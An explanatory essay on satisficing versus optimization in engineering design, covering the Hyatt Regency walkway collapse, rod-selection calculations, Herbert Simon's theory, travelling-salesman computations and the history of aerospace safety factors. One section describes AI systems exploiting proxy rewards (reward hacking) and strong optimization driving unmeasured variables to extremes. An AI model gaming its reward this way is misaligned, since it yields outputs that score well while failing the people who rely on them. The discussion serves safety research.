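# Satisficing and safety margins in engineering design

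## Constraints, objectives and the argument from engineering

Satisficing means searching until an option meets set standards and then accepting it, without looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, named the practice, and much of engineering resembles it. The designer of a bridge or a pump works from a list of requirements, allows some strength beyond what the expected loads demand (a safety margin), and stops when calculations and tests show that the design meets the requirements. Engineers also sometimes pick a quantity such as weight or cost and have a computer search for the design with the lowest value. Most projects mix the two approaches. The difference now matters outside engineering because some artificial intelligence researchers think that searching too hard for a best answer is dangerous, and the engineer's habit of stopping once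 a design meets the requirements looks like a way to avoid that danger.

### A rod that holds up a walkway

In the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, steel rods hung from the roof, each holding up one end of a beam under a walkway. Two walkways fell there in July 1981, killing 114 people. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) gives the figures that the engineers had to work with.

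The load on the rod is the force pulling on it from the weight of the walkway and the people on it. The rod's strength is the greatest load it can carry. Kansas City's building code required the rods between the roof and the fourth-floor walkway to carry 40.7 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). For strength, engineers used an "allowable" capacity, which includes a safety factor and so is well below the load that would break the rod.

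A constraint is a condition that a design either meets or fails, such as "the rod's allowable capacity must be at least 40.7 kips." A rod with an allowable capacity of 60 kips meets this constraint no better than a rod with 41. A constraint written into the specification of a product or system is called a requirement. A design that meets all its constraints is called a feasible design.

The rods in the hotel were not feasible. They were 1¼ inches across, and their steel had a yield stress of 36 ksi, meaning that it began to stretch permanently at 36,000 pounds per square inch. Each rod had an allowable capacity of 20.9 kips, about half of what the code required. The design called for 60 ksi steel, but that would have raised the capacity only to 34.9 kips. The original 1¾-inch rods, even in the weaker steel, would have had a capacity of 41.0 kips, 0.3 kips more than required.

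The collapse, however, happened because a nut at the end of one rod pulled through the beam it held up, not because a rod failed. In tests, that connection failed at 18.6 kips, when it too was required to hold 40.7. A late change from one continuous rod to two separate ones had roughly doubled the load on the connection, but the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) concluded that even the original arrangement would have had only about 60 percent of the capacity expected under the code. A walkway with 1¾-inch rods would therefore have met the constraint on the rods but still been infeasible, because a feasible design must meet every constraint, whether or not anyone checked it.

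### A rod that passes, the lightest rod, the strongest rod

A little algebra helps in comparing rods. Vedvik (2024), in *Materials selection*, a set of teaching notes for engineers, works through the case of a rod under tension. Let the rod have length L and cross-sectional area A, and let it carry a load F. Its material has strength σ (the stress it can bear) and density ρ. The stress in the rod is F/A, and it must not exceed σ, so

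A ≥ F/σ.

The mass of the rod is m = ρLA. Putting the smallest permitted area into that formula gives

m ≥ (F × L) × (ρ/σ).

The building determines the first bracket, since it fixes both the load and the length. The second bracket depends only on the material. The lightest rod that is strong enough is therefore made of the material with the highest ratio of strength to density, and has exactly the area needed to carry the load.

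The table applies this to the walkway. Bernhardt gives the capacities of the 1¼-inch and 1¾-inch rods; the capacities of the other two are approximate, scaled from these by area. The weights are for ordinary steel at 490 pounds per cubic foot.

| Diameter and steel | Allowable capacity (kips) | Weight per foot (lb) | Carries 40.7 kips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1¼ in, 36 ksi | 20.9 | 4.2 | No |
| 1¼ in, 60 ksi | 34.9 | 4.2 | No |
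| 1.35 in, 60 ksi | 40.7 | 4.9 | Yes, just |
| 1¾ in, 36 ksi | 41.0 | 8.2 | Yes |
| 2 in, 60 ksi | 89 | 10.7 | Yes |

Suppose an engineer is told to "find a rod that passes". She goes down the supplier's list and takes the first one that can carry 40.7 kips. That may be the 1¾-inch rod, or the 2-inch rod if the list starts with the thicker ones. Either fully satisfies the instruction, which gives no basis for ranking the rods that pass.

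"Find the lightest rod that passes" adds an objective function, a rule that scores every design so that higher scores are better. Here the score could be the negative of the rod's weight. The constraints still determine which rods are admissible, and the objective ranks them. The lightest admissible rod is the 1.35-inch rod of 60 ksi steel, which is about 40 percent lighter than the 1¾-inch rod. It carries exactly the load the code requires, so the load requirement is a binding constraint, one that prevents any further reduction in weight. If the city had required 34.9 kips, the lightest passing rod would have shrunk to 1¼ inches, but an engineer who had already chosen the 1¾-inch rod would have had no reason to change it.

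Asking for the strongest rod makes strength the objective instead of a constraint. Doubling the diameter quadruples the strength (and the weight), and a thicker rod is always stronger than a thinner one of the same steel, so something else has to limit the search. If the hole in the beam admits nothing wider than 2 inches, the answer is the 2-inch rod of 60 ksi steel, which has more than twice the required capacity. The size of the hole is now the binding constraint, and the 40.7 kips figure no longer affects the choice.

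*Engineering Design Optimization*, a university textbook by Martins and Ning, compares the conventional design process with one that uses optimization. Both begin with a specification and an initial design, but they end differently. In the conventional process, engineers evaluate the design and change it until they decide it is good enough. With a rigorous optimization algorithm, the design is final only when no similar design scores better. An engineering optimum is therefore often only the best among similar designs, and a much better one may exist where the algorithm never searched.

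### Expected utility, proxies and optimization pressure

Discussions of AI add a few terms to these, the first of which is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Utility measures how far one outcome is preferable to the others. If a standing walkway has a utility of 100 and a collapsed one −10,000, a rod with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing has an expected utility of 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000, or 89.9. At 1 in 10,000 the expected utility is 98.99, and at 1 in a million it is 99.99. If nothing else enters the utilities, an agent that maximizes expected utility will always choose the safer rod, however small the gain, whereas an engineer with a pass mark of 1 in 10,000 would treat the last two as equally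 acceptable.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Rod strength is a decent proxy for the safety of a suspended walkway as long as the rod is the weakest part. It was a poor proxy at the Hyatt, where the beam would have slid off the end of even the thickest rod in the catalogue and left the rod undamaged.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score, and one can measure it by how rare the chosen option is among those available. The measure goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which counts, in bits, how many times one must halve the set of all possible outcomes to get down to the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that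 good, so the result is worth two bits. If a catalogue lists 1,024 rods and half of them pass, finding one that passes is worth one bit, and finding the lightest one that passes is worth ten. The number of bits measures how rare the result is, not how much work it took to find. A clerk with a catalogue sorted by weight could find the ten-bit rod in a minute.

### Why strong optimization worries some AI researchers

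Engineers know this problem well, and Martins and Ning warn that an optimizer tends to exploit any weakness in how its user has stated the problem. If the user asks for minimum weight but forgets to set a lower limit on thickness, the program will produce parts of negative size, because their calculated weight is negative. Vedvik gives a less absurd example, in which lithium ranks first among metals for making a light power cable of a given resistance. A lithium cable would have a third of the mass of a copper one, but lithium reacts violently with water. An engineer who sees that result adds the missing constraint and runs the search again.

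The worry about AI starts from the possibility that nobody catches the answer in time. The computer scientist Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he wrote. The search for the strongest rod does this to weight and cost, which its objective leaves out. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim as likely where maximizing drives some variable to values that would not otherwise occur, but points out that the result might differ if the variables need only reach plausible values. For example, a search for any rod that carries 40.7 kips puts no particular pressure on weight.

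The worry applies to modern AI systems because developers cannot write down what they want as a formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that they instead train on a proxy reward, built from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the system toward unusual outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's own training, and the score is least trustworthy for these outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they found that the proxy score kept rising with further optimization, while performance by the true standard peaked and then declined. The "true standard" was itself a fixed model that stood in for human judgment, so the experiment shows the pattern clearly but in an artificial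 setting.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe by maximizing a proxy reward unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. It also proves that, under certain conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities tightly enough can lead to better results than today's, even with a crude proxy. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, lists strong optimization as one of three core reasons why it is hard to make very capable AI do what people intend, because strong optimization puts stress on every flaw in a system. This concern motivates interest in mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing its score to extremes.

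### The argument in four premises

Engineering seems to offer a working example of satisficing. Engineers have built suspension bridges, jet engines and nuclear reactors, apparently by meeting requirements.

1. Engineers stop at good enough. They accept a design when it meets its requirements with some margin, and they do not go on to look for the best one.
2. Their success comes from doing so. Bridges stand and aircraft fly because engineers met the constraints, and nobody had to push a score to its limit along the way.
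3. Hard, valuable tasks therefore need no extreme optimization. If this way of working was enough for some of the hardest things people have ever made, it should be enough for other hard things.
4. AI problem solvers can take over the same stance. An AI system that searches for solutions to a task can work to a specification, as an engineer does, and stop when it has met it.

This view is compatible with engineers often optimizing a little, for instance by making a rod lighter when it already meets the specification. The claim is only that they don't need to find the most extreme design. The walkway needs a rod that carries the load, and that rod would serve the hotel's guests just as well even if a somewhat lighter one were possible and nobody had found it. Premise 3 is also compatible with specifications that are very hard to meet. If only one design in a billion meets a specification,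 an engineer who finds that design has applied about thirty bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, without trying to maximize anything.

Premise 4 extends the habit from people to AI systems. Users would give the system a list of requirements instead of a score to maximize. The requirements would be that the rod carry 40.7 kips, fit a 2-inch hole and cost no more than a stated sum, and that its connection to the beam hold. The system would search until it found a design that met every requirement, then return it and stop.

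## Simon's account of design as satisficing

The AI system in premise 4 would accept the first design that met every requirement. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes people who choose in much the same way. Economists at the time assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, can calculate what each would bring him, and picks the one he ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in a choice of any complexity, so he proposed a procedure that people could carry out. He later turned it into a theory of design.

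### Aspiration levels

In Simon's example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. He considers higher offers satisfactory and lower ones unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, the standard an option must reach before he accepts it.

Simon gave two reasons for treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though the seller would presumably prefer the larger sum. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he never chooses between those two prices. Also, if extra money matters less and less to him above a certain point, a scale with only two values approximates his preferences fairly well.

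Most choices involve several dimensions. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common unit for them. A satisficer sets an aspiration level on each dimension and accepts a job only if it reaches all of them, so she never has to work out how much salary a better climate is worth. If Vᵢ is an option's pay-off on dimension i and kᵢ is the aspiration level, the option is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

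Aspiration levels therefore work like the constraints on the walkway's rods. Simon himself compared aspiration levels to constraints, using the example of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and all the constraints are linear formulas. A planner who must maximize output has to find the best feasible plan. If she needs only to exceed a stated output, she can make that a constraint and accept any plan that meets all the constraints.

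Aspiration levels also rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she finds few. Suppose a job seeker wants a salary of $60,000. If the first three employers all offer it, she may start asking for $70,000, and if nobody has offered it after two months, she may begin to consider $50,000 reasonable. Rising levels reduce the number of acceptable options, while falling levels help ensure that the search ends. Instead of lowering her standards, she can also look at more jobs, and Simon expected more persistent searchers to rely more on this. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

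Simon's idea that targets adjust to how hard they are to meet fits engineering only in part. A client may relax a target for weight or cost when nobody can reach it, but the designer of a walkway in Kansas City could not relax the building code's requirement of 40.7 kips, however hard it was to find a suitable rod. The designer could only widen the search to thicker rods, stronger steel or a different way of hanging the walkway. The requirement also did not rise if the first rod in the catalogue passed easily.

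### Generating, testing and stopping

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Simon (1996) treats design as a cycle in which the designer generates a possible design, tests it against the requirements and constraints, and generates another if it fails. These cycles can be nested. For example, the search for a walkway includes a search for a way to hang it, which includes a search for a rod.

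The designer stops searching at the first option that meets her aspiration levels on all dimensions. If no option does, she looks for new ones, while her aspirations on one or more dimensions gradually fall until an option meets them. That option may be a new design or one she rejected earlier.

Because the designer accepts the first option that passes, the result depends on the order in which the designer thinks of the options. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. In 1955 Simon admitted that he could not predict which mate such a player would find, since there was no theory of the order in which people examine their options.

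Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Looking ahead sixteen moves, eight by each player, would normally mean considering about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for positions that were clearly won, he needed to consider fewer than 100.

In 1956 Simon extended the idea to animals in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". In his autobiography, *Models of my life*, he recalls building the paper's formal model around the metaphor of a maze, to show how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive. An animal in the maze needs to find some food before it starves, not the best food there, and its chances depend mostly on how thickly the food is scattered.

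### How long a search takes

Simon compared the designer to someone searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with. The search time depends on how densely such needles are scattered through the hay, and hardly at all on the size of the haystack. Similarly, a satisfactory design takes longer to find when such designs are rarer among the possible ones.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a fraction p of all designs passes, and that a designer tries designs at random. Let E be the average number of trials she needs. She always makes the first trial. With probability 1 − p it fails, and she is back where she started, with E more trials to expect. So

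E = 1 + (1 − p)E,

which gives E = 1/p. If one design in 1,000 passes, she needs 1,000 trials on average. Luck matters a good deal: half of all such searches end within 693 trials, but one in twenty takes more than about 3,000.

The table compares this with the number of trials needed to be certain of finding the best design if every design must be checked.

| Designs in the haystack | Share that passes | Average trials to find one that passes | Trials to be certain of the best |
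|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | about 1 million | 1 billion |

Stricter standards lengthen a satisficer's search, but a larger set of possible designs does not if the share of acceptable ones stays the same. If only one design in ten meets each requirement, and the requirements are independent, each extra requirement makes the search ten times as long on average. With six requirements, the designer needs an average of a million trials. Satisficing on a demanding specification can therefore take longer than finding the best item in a short catalogue.

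The last column also makes optimizing look harder than it often is. A catalogue sorted by weight removes most of the work, and linear programming finds a best plan without checking every plan. Satisficing has its greatest advantage when the designs are in no useful order, and that advantage can shrink to almost nothing when a search can exploit the problem's structure.

### Simplified models and realistic ones

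Simon pointed out that the algorithms of operations research, the branch of mathematics that helps firms to plan, can exploit structure to find optimal answers to problems with hundreds or thousands of variables. But an analyst must first put the real problem into a form that the algorithm can handle, for instance by replacing curved relationships with straight lines. Heuristic search, which Simon saw as artificial intelligence's contribution to business, instead uses rules of thumb to decide where to look. It can work with a much more detailed model, but it generally finds only satisfactory answers.

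Decision makers often have to choose between the best answer to a simplified problem and a good enough answer to a more realistic one. Simon thought either could be preferable, depending on the case. He added that the optimum of a simplified model will rarely be optimal in the real world, though experience shows it will often be satisfactory. A manager who uses an optimizing program therefore usually ends up with a good enough decision as well.

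The formula for the lightest rod is a simplified model of this kind. It gives an exact optimum for the rod but leaves out the nut and the beam, where the Hyatt walkway failed. The walkway would have been safer, though with a heavier rod, if an engineer had checked all three parts and accepted the first combination that passed.

### Inability and preference

Simon wrote that nobody "in his right mind" will satisfice if he can equally well optimize. He said that people in business accept good-enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice."

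A designer may satisfice from inability or by preference. One who satisfices from inability would take the best design if she could find it, and stops only because she can't. One who satisfices by preference stops at a design that passes even when a better one is easy to find. The two behave alike as long as searching is hard. If both had a fast computer and a complete catalogue, the designer who had satisficed from inability would find the lightest rod, while the other would still take the first rod that passes.

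Simon's theory is about people who settle for a good enough option because they are unable to find the best one. A chess player who stops at the first forced mate could easily check for another, but he is not an exception to the theory, because he gives up nothing by stopping when a win is the best possible result. A hotel owner does give something up if the search stops at the first rod that passes, since a lighter rod that also passes would save money on steel.

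Simon also thought that the gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one matters a great deal. Some economists, perhaps most vocally Milton Friedman, argued instead that the gap is of no great importance, so economists can safely assume that people optimize.

Simon's work therefore only partly supports the argument from engineering. He agreed that designers stop at good enough, which is premise 1, but on his account they no longer have a reason to stop once searching takes little effort. Premise 4 requires a problem solver that stops even then.

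### Fifty cities and 85,900

Simon's example of being unable to optimize was the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a given set and returns to the start. In principle, measuring every possible tour would solve it, but fifty cities allow about 3 × 10⁶² tours. Simon wrote that nobody had found an algorithm that could handle a set of, say, fifty cities with a tolerable amount of computing.

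Mathematicians have since gone far beyond fifty. The largest instance with a proven shortest tour has 85,900 points, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. It comes from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, and a program called Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006. The largest instance based on a road map is a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, solved in 2025. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, which describes the solution, also mentions that smaller problems have become routine. For a tour with 2,141 stops in the city of Daejeon, the researchers start Concorde with its default settings and wait.

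The program Concorde can find the shortest tour without measuring every one. It first solves an easier problem, in which a "tour" may use fractions of a link between two stops. No real tour can be shorter than the answer to this problem, so the answer is a lower bound. Concorde then raises the bound by adding rules that every real tour satisfies. When adding rules no longer raises it much, the program picks a feature, such as a particular link, and splits the problem into tours that use the link and tours that don't. Once the lower bound reaches the length of the best known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

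The Korean computation shows how much effort can go into proving that a tour is the shortest. The computer scientist Keld Helsgaun received the data on December 10, 2024, and within an hour he had a tour only 0.09 percent longer than the shortest possible one. A satisficer would probably have stopped there. Helsgaun found the shortest tour the next day, but proving that it was the shortest took about two more months. The whole project used about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

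For still larger problems, researchers can show that a tour is close to the shortest without knowing what the shortest is. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers about 1.9 million places around the world, and Helsgaun's tour of them is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest one. Anyone who will accept a tour within a tenth of a percent of the shortest can stop there.

A realistic limit on how much each delivery truck can carry makes it difficult again to find a provably optimal solution, even for problems about a hundredth of the size. The company then has to decide which truck serves which customers as well as the order of the stops. CVRPLib, a library of such problems, has a widely used set of 100 with between 100 and 1,000 customers each. Researchers have proved solutions optimal for only 61 of them, although most of the best known solutions to the other 39 are probably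 optimal too.

Simon's contrast between simplified and realistic models therefore still holds, although his example is badly out of date. Which problems an engineer cannot optimize depends on the algorithms and computers available. If she satisfices only because she cannot optimize, she will optimize more and more problems as those tools improve.

### Counting the cost of searching

Some researchers doubt that satisficing is distinct from maximizing. Searching takes time and money, so stopping early may be the best choice once both are counted. On this view, the engineer who accepts the first rod that passes has maximized, because the likely saving from a lighter rod would have been less than the cost of searching for one.

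Simon worked through a case of this kind in an appendix to his 1955 paper, again using the sale of a house. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the third day he must take whatever he is offered, which will be $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore accept anything above $15,000. He then has an even chance of selling that day, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise expects $15,000 on the last day, so at the start of the second day he can expect $16,250. On the first day he should therefore accept only an offer above $16,250. He looks like a satisficer whose aspiration level falls, but each level maximizes his expected price.

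The objection is correct in this case. But to set the right price, the seller needs nearly complete information about the offers he is likely to get on every later day. Simon wrote that a seller without this information will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust it until he receives an offer he accepts, "without ever making probability calculations."

Simon's general reply was that people do not usually know how much effort it would take to find a better option, and have no set of weights for combining their different goals. If they knew both, they could calculate the best time to stop searching. An engineer looking for a better way to connect a rod to a beam cannot do this calculation, because the effort depends on how many ideas she would have to try before one worked, which she learns by trying them.

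In *Satisficing Revisited*, Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) argue that methods that include computing effort in the utility function find an optimum only for a modified criterion, and that proponents of these methods do not explain how a person in the middle of a decision would choose that criterion. The methods also risk a regress, because working out how long to search takes effort, so one could ask how long to spend on working that out, and so on. Goodrich and colleagues think the regress can end if the decision maker does not have to justify the rule she uses, for example because evolution or the designer of a machine has supplied it.

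The reply succeeds against the claim that satisficers are secretly calculating an optimum, but an outsider who knows the costs can still judge whether someone stopped searching too early. Simon accepted this, and wrote that comparing two ways of deciding usually requires constructing a broader standard that covers both.

The two sides agree that a searcher's standard for accepting an option should be higher when the search is easier. Suppose the seller can get as many offers as he likes, over the same range of prices, at $800 each. His best acceptance price is $16,000, the point at which the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost. If each offer costs only $200, his best acceptance price is $18,000. In Simon's account, too, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find.

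### Engineers thinking aloud

*How Engineers Think of Design*, a chapter of *The Design of Design*, sketches a model that bears on whether working designers behave as Simon described. Engineers seem to have this model in mind, usually without spelling it out. In this model, the engineer makes one decision after another as long as the design remains feasible, and backtracks when it doesn't. After completing a design, she tries to improve on it with another. She stops when the result is good enough or time runs out, and takes the best design she has.

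Ullman, Dietterich and Stauffer (1988), in *A Model of the Mechanical Design Process Based on Empirical Data*, compared such ideas with recordings of engineers. They gave each of five mechanical engineers one of two realistic problems and taped them thinking aloud for six to ten hours each. Two designed the plastic case and electrical contacts for three batteries in a computer clock. The other three designed a machine to dip both sides of an aluminum plate in a chemical bath. The researchers analysed 19 passages in detail, totalling 204 minutes of the 46 hours of tape.

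The researchers concluded that "our designer subjects are satisficers, not optimizers." The engineers rarely compared proposals with each other. Of the 141 comparisons in these passages, only 13 percent involved more than one proposal, and most of those came early, when the ideas were still rough. In the rest, the engineer compared a single proposal with the constraints. The engineers rejected only 12 percent of the 257 proposals they considered. When a proposal fell short, they usually repaired it or worked it out in more detail. They considered alternatives only within short stretches of work, about a minute long on average, and never developed several complete designs in order to choose the best.

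The engineers accepted a proposal when it compared well with the constraints they had in mind, and a third of the time they accepted something without visible evaluation. The recordings did not show what counted as satisfactory. Ullman and colleagues suggested, only as a hypothesis, that designers estimate how good a solution they can hope for and revise the estimate if they keep failing. This is close to Simon's falling aspiration level.

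A design can also pass the constraints an engineer has in mind and still fail others. The engineers rarely considered more than three or four constraints at once. One forgot that a robot with a quarter-inch suction gripper had to be able to pick up his battery contacts, and noticed only when he was working out the details. During the early, conceptual work, 39 percent of the constraints the engineers used came from the problem they were given, but this fell to 8 percent when they laid out the parts. By then they were mostly checking the design against limits that followed from their own earlier decisions or that they had added themselves, such as one engineer's rule against using adhesives.

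Stopping early sometimes went badly. One engineer had a concept for his dipping machine in less than half an hour, then spent about two hours patching a poor early decision. Ullman and colleagues thought he should have abandoned it much sooner, but the more work he put into it, the less likely he was to do so. Neither of the two readings of satisficing describes him well. He kept his design because he was attached to it, although he was able to start again and nothing suggests that he preferred a design with faults.

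The percentages are rough because the study had only five engineers, each working alone for a day on an unfamiliar problem. The study supports premise 1 as a description of how engineers work. It can't support premise 2, that they succeed because they stop at a good enough design, because nobody built the machines or the battery cases to see whether they worked.

Ball, Evans and Dennis, in *Cognitive processes in engineering design* (1994), studied real projects instead, using diaries kept by electronics engineers with some experience and interviews with them. The engineers worked systematically, dividing a problem into parts and working out one part in detail before turning to the next. Only 12 percent of what they did departed from this order, sometimes because of demands from other people. This order can make it harder for a designer to change her mind, because if she works out one part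 in full before discovering that the overall arrangement was a poor choice, she has a lot of work to throw away, as the engineer with the dipping machine did.

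## What safety factors and margins cover

The engineers Ullman recorded compared each proposal with the constraints they had in mind. Engineers usually set a strength constraint well above the load they expect. Before checking the design, they multiply the expected load by a number called the factor of safety, or divide the part's strength by it. The margin of safety is the strength left over after this adjustment, as a fraction of the strength required.

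### Both numbers for one bracket

Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, written for NASA, give the definitions that aerospace engineers use. The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. The ultimate load is the larger load that they design it to withstand without breaking:

ultimate load = factor of safety × limit load.

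The allowable ultimate load is the highest load that will not make the material fail, and the margin of safety compares it with the ultimate load:

margin of safety = allowable ultimate load / (factor of safety × limit load) − 1.

Suppose a bracket in an aircraft has a limit load of 20,000 pounds and can hold up to 33,000. With a factor of safety of 1.5, its ultimate load is 30,000 pounds and its margin is 33,000/30,000 − 1, or 0.10, so the bracket is 10 percent stronger than it has to be. It would meet the requirement with any margin of zero or more.

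Engineers also check whether a part will stay bent or stretched after the load is removed. *Strength and deformation* (2010), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure of a large airplane to carry its limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load for at least three seconds without failure. If the bracket begins to deform permanently at 24,000 pounds, its margin on this check is 24,000/20,000 − 1, or 0.20. Between 24,000 and 33,000 pounds, it may stay bent after the load is removed, but it will not break.

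At the Hyatt, the rods' "allowable" capacities already included a safety factor, so their margins can be calculated without applying another. The 1¾-inch rod would have had a margin of 41.0/40.7 − 1, or 0.007. The rods in the building had a margin of −0.49.

The meaning of "margin" varies between fields. Raju and colleagues note that many textbooks define the factor of safety as a part's actual strength divided by its limit load, and the margin as that ratio minus one. A bracket with a factor of 1.65 therefore has a margin of 0.65. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Hansson uses "safety margin" for a reserve that is added rather than multiplied, such as the minimum distance between airplanes in flight.

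### From 2.0 to 1.5

Numerical safety factors seem to date from the second half of the nineteenth century. Hansson mentions that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an 1858 textbook by W. J. M. Rankine, and that a German railroad engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension in the 1860s. Aircraft builders had the same idea from the beginning. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history from a US Air Force laboratory, quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that his machine would support about five times his weight.

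In the 1920s, designers of American military aircraft used an ultimate load factor, which is the number of times its own weight an airplane must support before it breaks. They did not use a separate limit load. Engineers assumed the ultimate load was about twice the load a plane would probably meet, so the nominal factor of safety was 2.0.

Flight tests soon made that hard to believe. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter and recorded 7.8 g (7.8 times the plane's weight), when the design figure was 8.5. The army raised the figure for fighters to 12, but by 1930 a pilot had reached 9 g in a fighter built to that figure, which gives a factor of only 1.33 (12 divided by 9).

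The same test program in 1930 measured tail loads of about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the factor should be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another used the same data, assumed a factor of 1.5, and found them about right. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, say that nobody could support 1.5 statistically at the time. But pilots were regularly flying airplanes to two-thirds of their ultimate load, and the structures were holding up.

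The Army Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934, in a revision of its design handbook. It entered the civil rules the same year. F. R. Shanley, who worked on those rules, liked the lower factor because it allowed higher loads in flight. A fighter that breaks at 12 g may fly at up to 6 g with a factor of 2.0, and at up to 8 g with a factor of 1.5.

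Raju and colleagues instead trace the factor of 1.5 to the ratio between the breaking strength and the yield strength of 17ST, the common aluminum alloy of the time. Muller and Schmid put that ratio at about 1.7. A newer alloy, 24ST, had a ratio close to 1.5, but the Air Corps had already applied the factor to tails when 24ST was just coming into use. Muller and Schmid's version is more convincing because it fits the dates and relies on two engineers who had worked on the requirements. One of them, A. Epstein, called the factor an opinion of what was representative of flight in service.

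*The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) reports that Germany's safety factor moved between 1.8 and 2.0, while Britain used 2.0 until 1936 and later came down to 1.5. A lower factor did not always mean a weaker airplane, because countries also set different limit loads. For very heavy aircraft, the American rules applied a factor of 1.5 to a limit load of 2.5 g, which gives 3.75 g. The German rules applied a higher factor, 1.8, to a limit load of 2.0 g, which gives only 3.6 g.

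The American figure has not changed since. As of February 2026, Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety*, still required a factor of 1.5 on the limit loads of large airplanes unless another rule specified otherwise.

Some spacecraft use a factor of safety of 1.4. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace that number to a study of the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane. The engineers chose 1.4 to save weight and paired it with an extra factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programs later accepted 1.4 without the extra factor. They made up for some of the lost strength by making excessive loads less likely, for example by updating flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent. In the 1990s a group of structural engineers from all the NASA centers agreed on 1.4 as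 the minimum for metal structures, whether or not the vehicle carries a crew.

A study of aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950 found that structural weight grows less than proportionally with the factor of safety, roughly as the factor to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore saves about 4 percent of the structure's weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10 percent. Returning from 1.5 to 2.0 would add about 19 percent.

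### What the factor is for

Zipay and colleagues, all structural engineers with long careers at NASA, wrote their paper because they kept meeting colleagues who misunderstood the factor. In their view it covers three things:

- loads in service that happen to exceed the limit load;
- bending of the structure above limit load that could threaten its integrity;
- parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed, but still within the manufacturing tolerance.

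The last item arises because a large spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, and analysts cannot work with the exact thickness of each. For parts where strength is critical, the Space Shuttle's rules let analysts use the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum, whichever was less. If a drawing allowed a plate to be 0.090 to 0.110 inches thick, the analyst could assume 0.099. If the plate is made 0.090 inches thick and loaded in tension, it is about 9 percent weaker than the analysis assumed, which reduces an intended safety factor of 1.5 to about 1.36.

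The paper also lists four things that the factor does not cover: errors in the structural analysis, poor design (such as the wrong material or a bad shape), ordinary variation in the strength of a metal, and manufacturing errors (such as misdrilled holes, the wrong fasteners or missing parts). Engineers already allow for variation in a metal's strength by using strength values with a statistical basis. If the extra strength happens to save a structure with a manufacturing error, Zipay and colleagues call that "merely a serendipitous occurrence."

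They object for similar reasons to a habit among spacecraft engineers of skipping strength tests when a part has a safety factor of 2.0. A high factor cannot make up for a mistake about how the load travels through a structure. In the Hyatt walkway, for example, the safety factor in the code did not help because the connection between rod and beam did not meet the code.

Other specialists draw the line elsewhere. The table compares four accounts.

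| Danger | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues | Hansson | Ebner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads higher than expected | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Inaccurate stress analysis or theory | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Variation in material strength | Not covered | Covered, unless major | Covered | Covered |
| Human error in design | Not covered | Not listed | Covered | Not listed |
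| Unknown ways of failing | Not listed | Not covered | Covered | Not listed |

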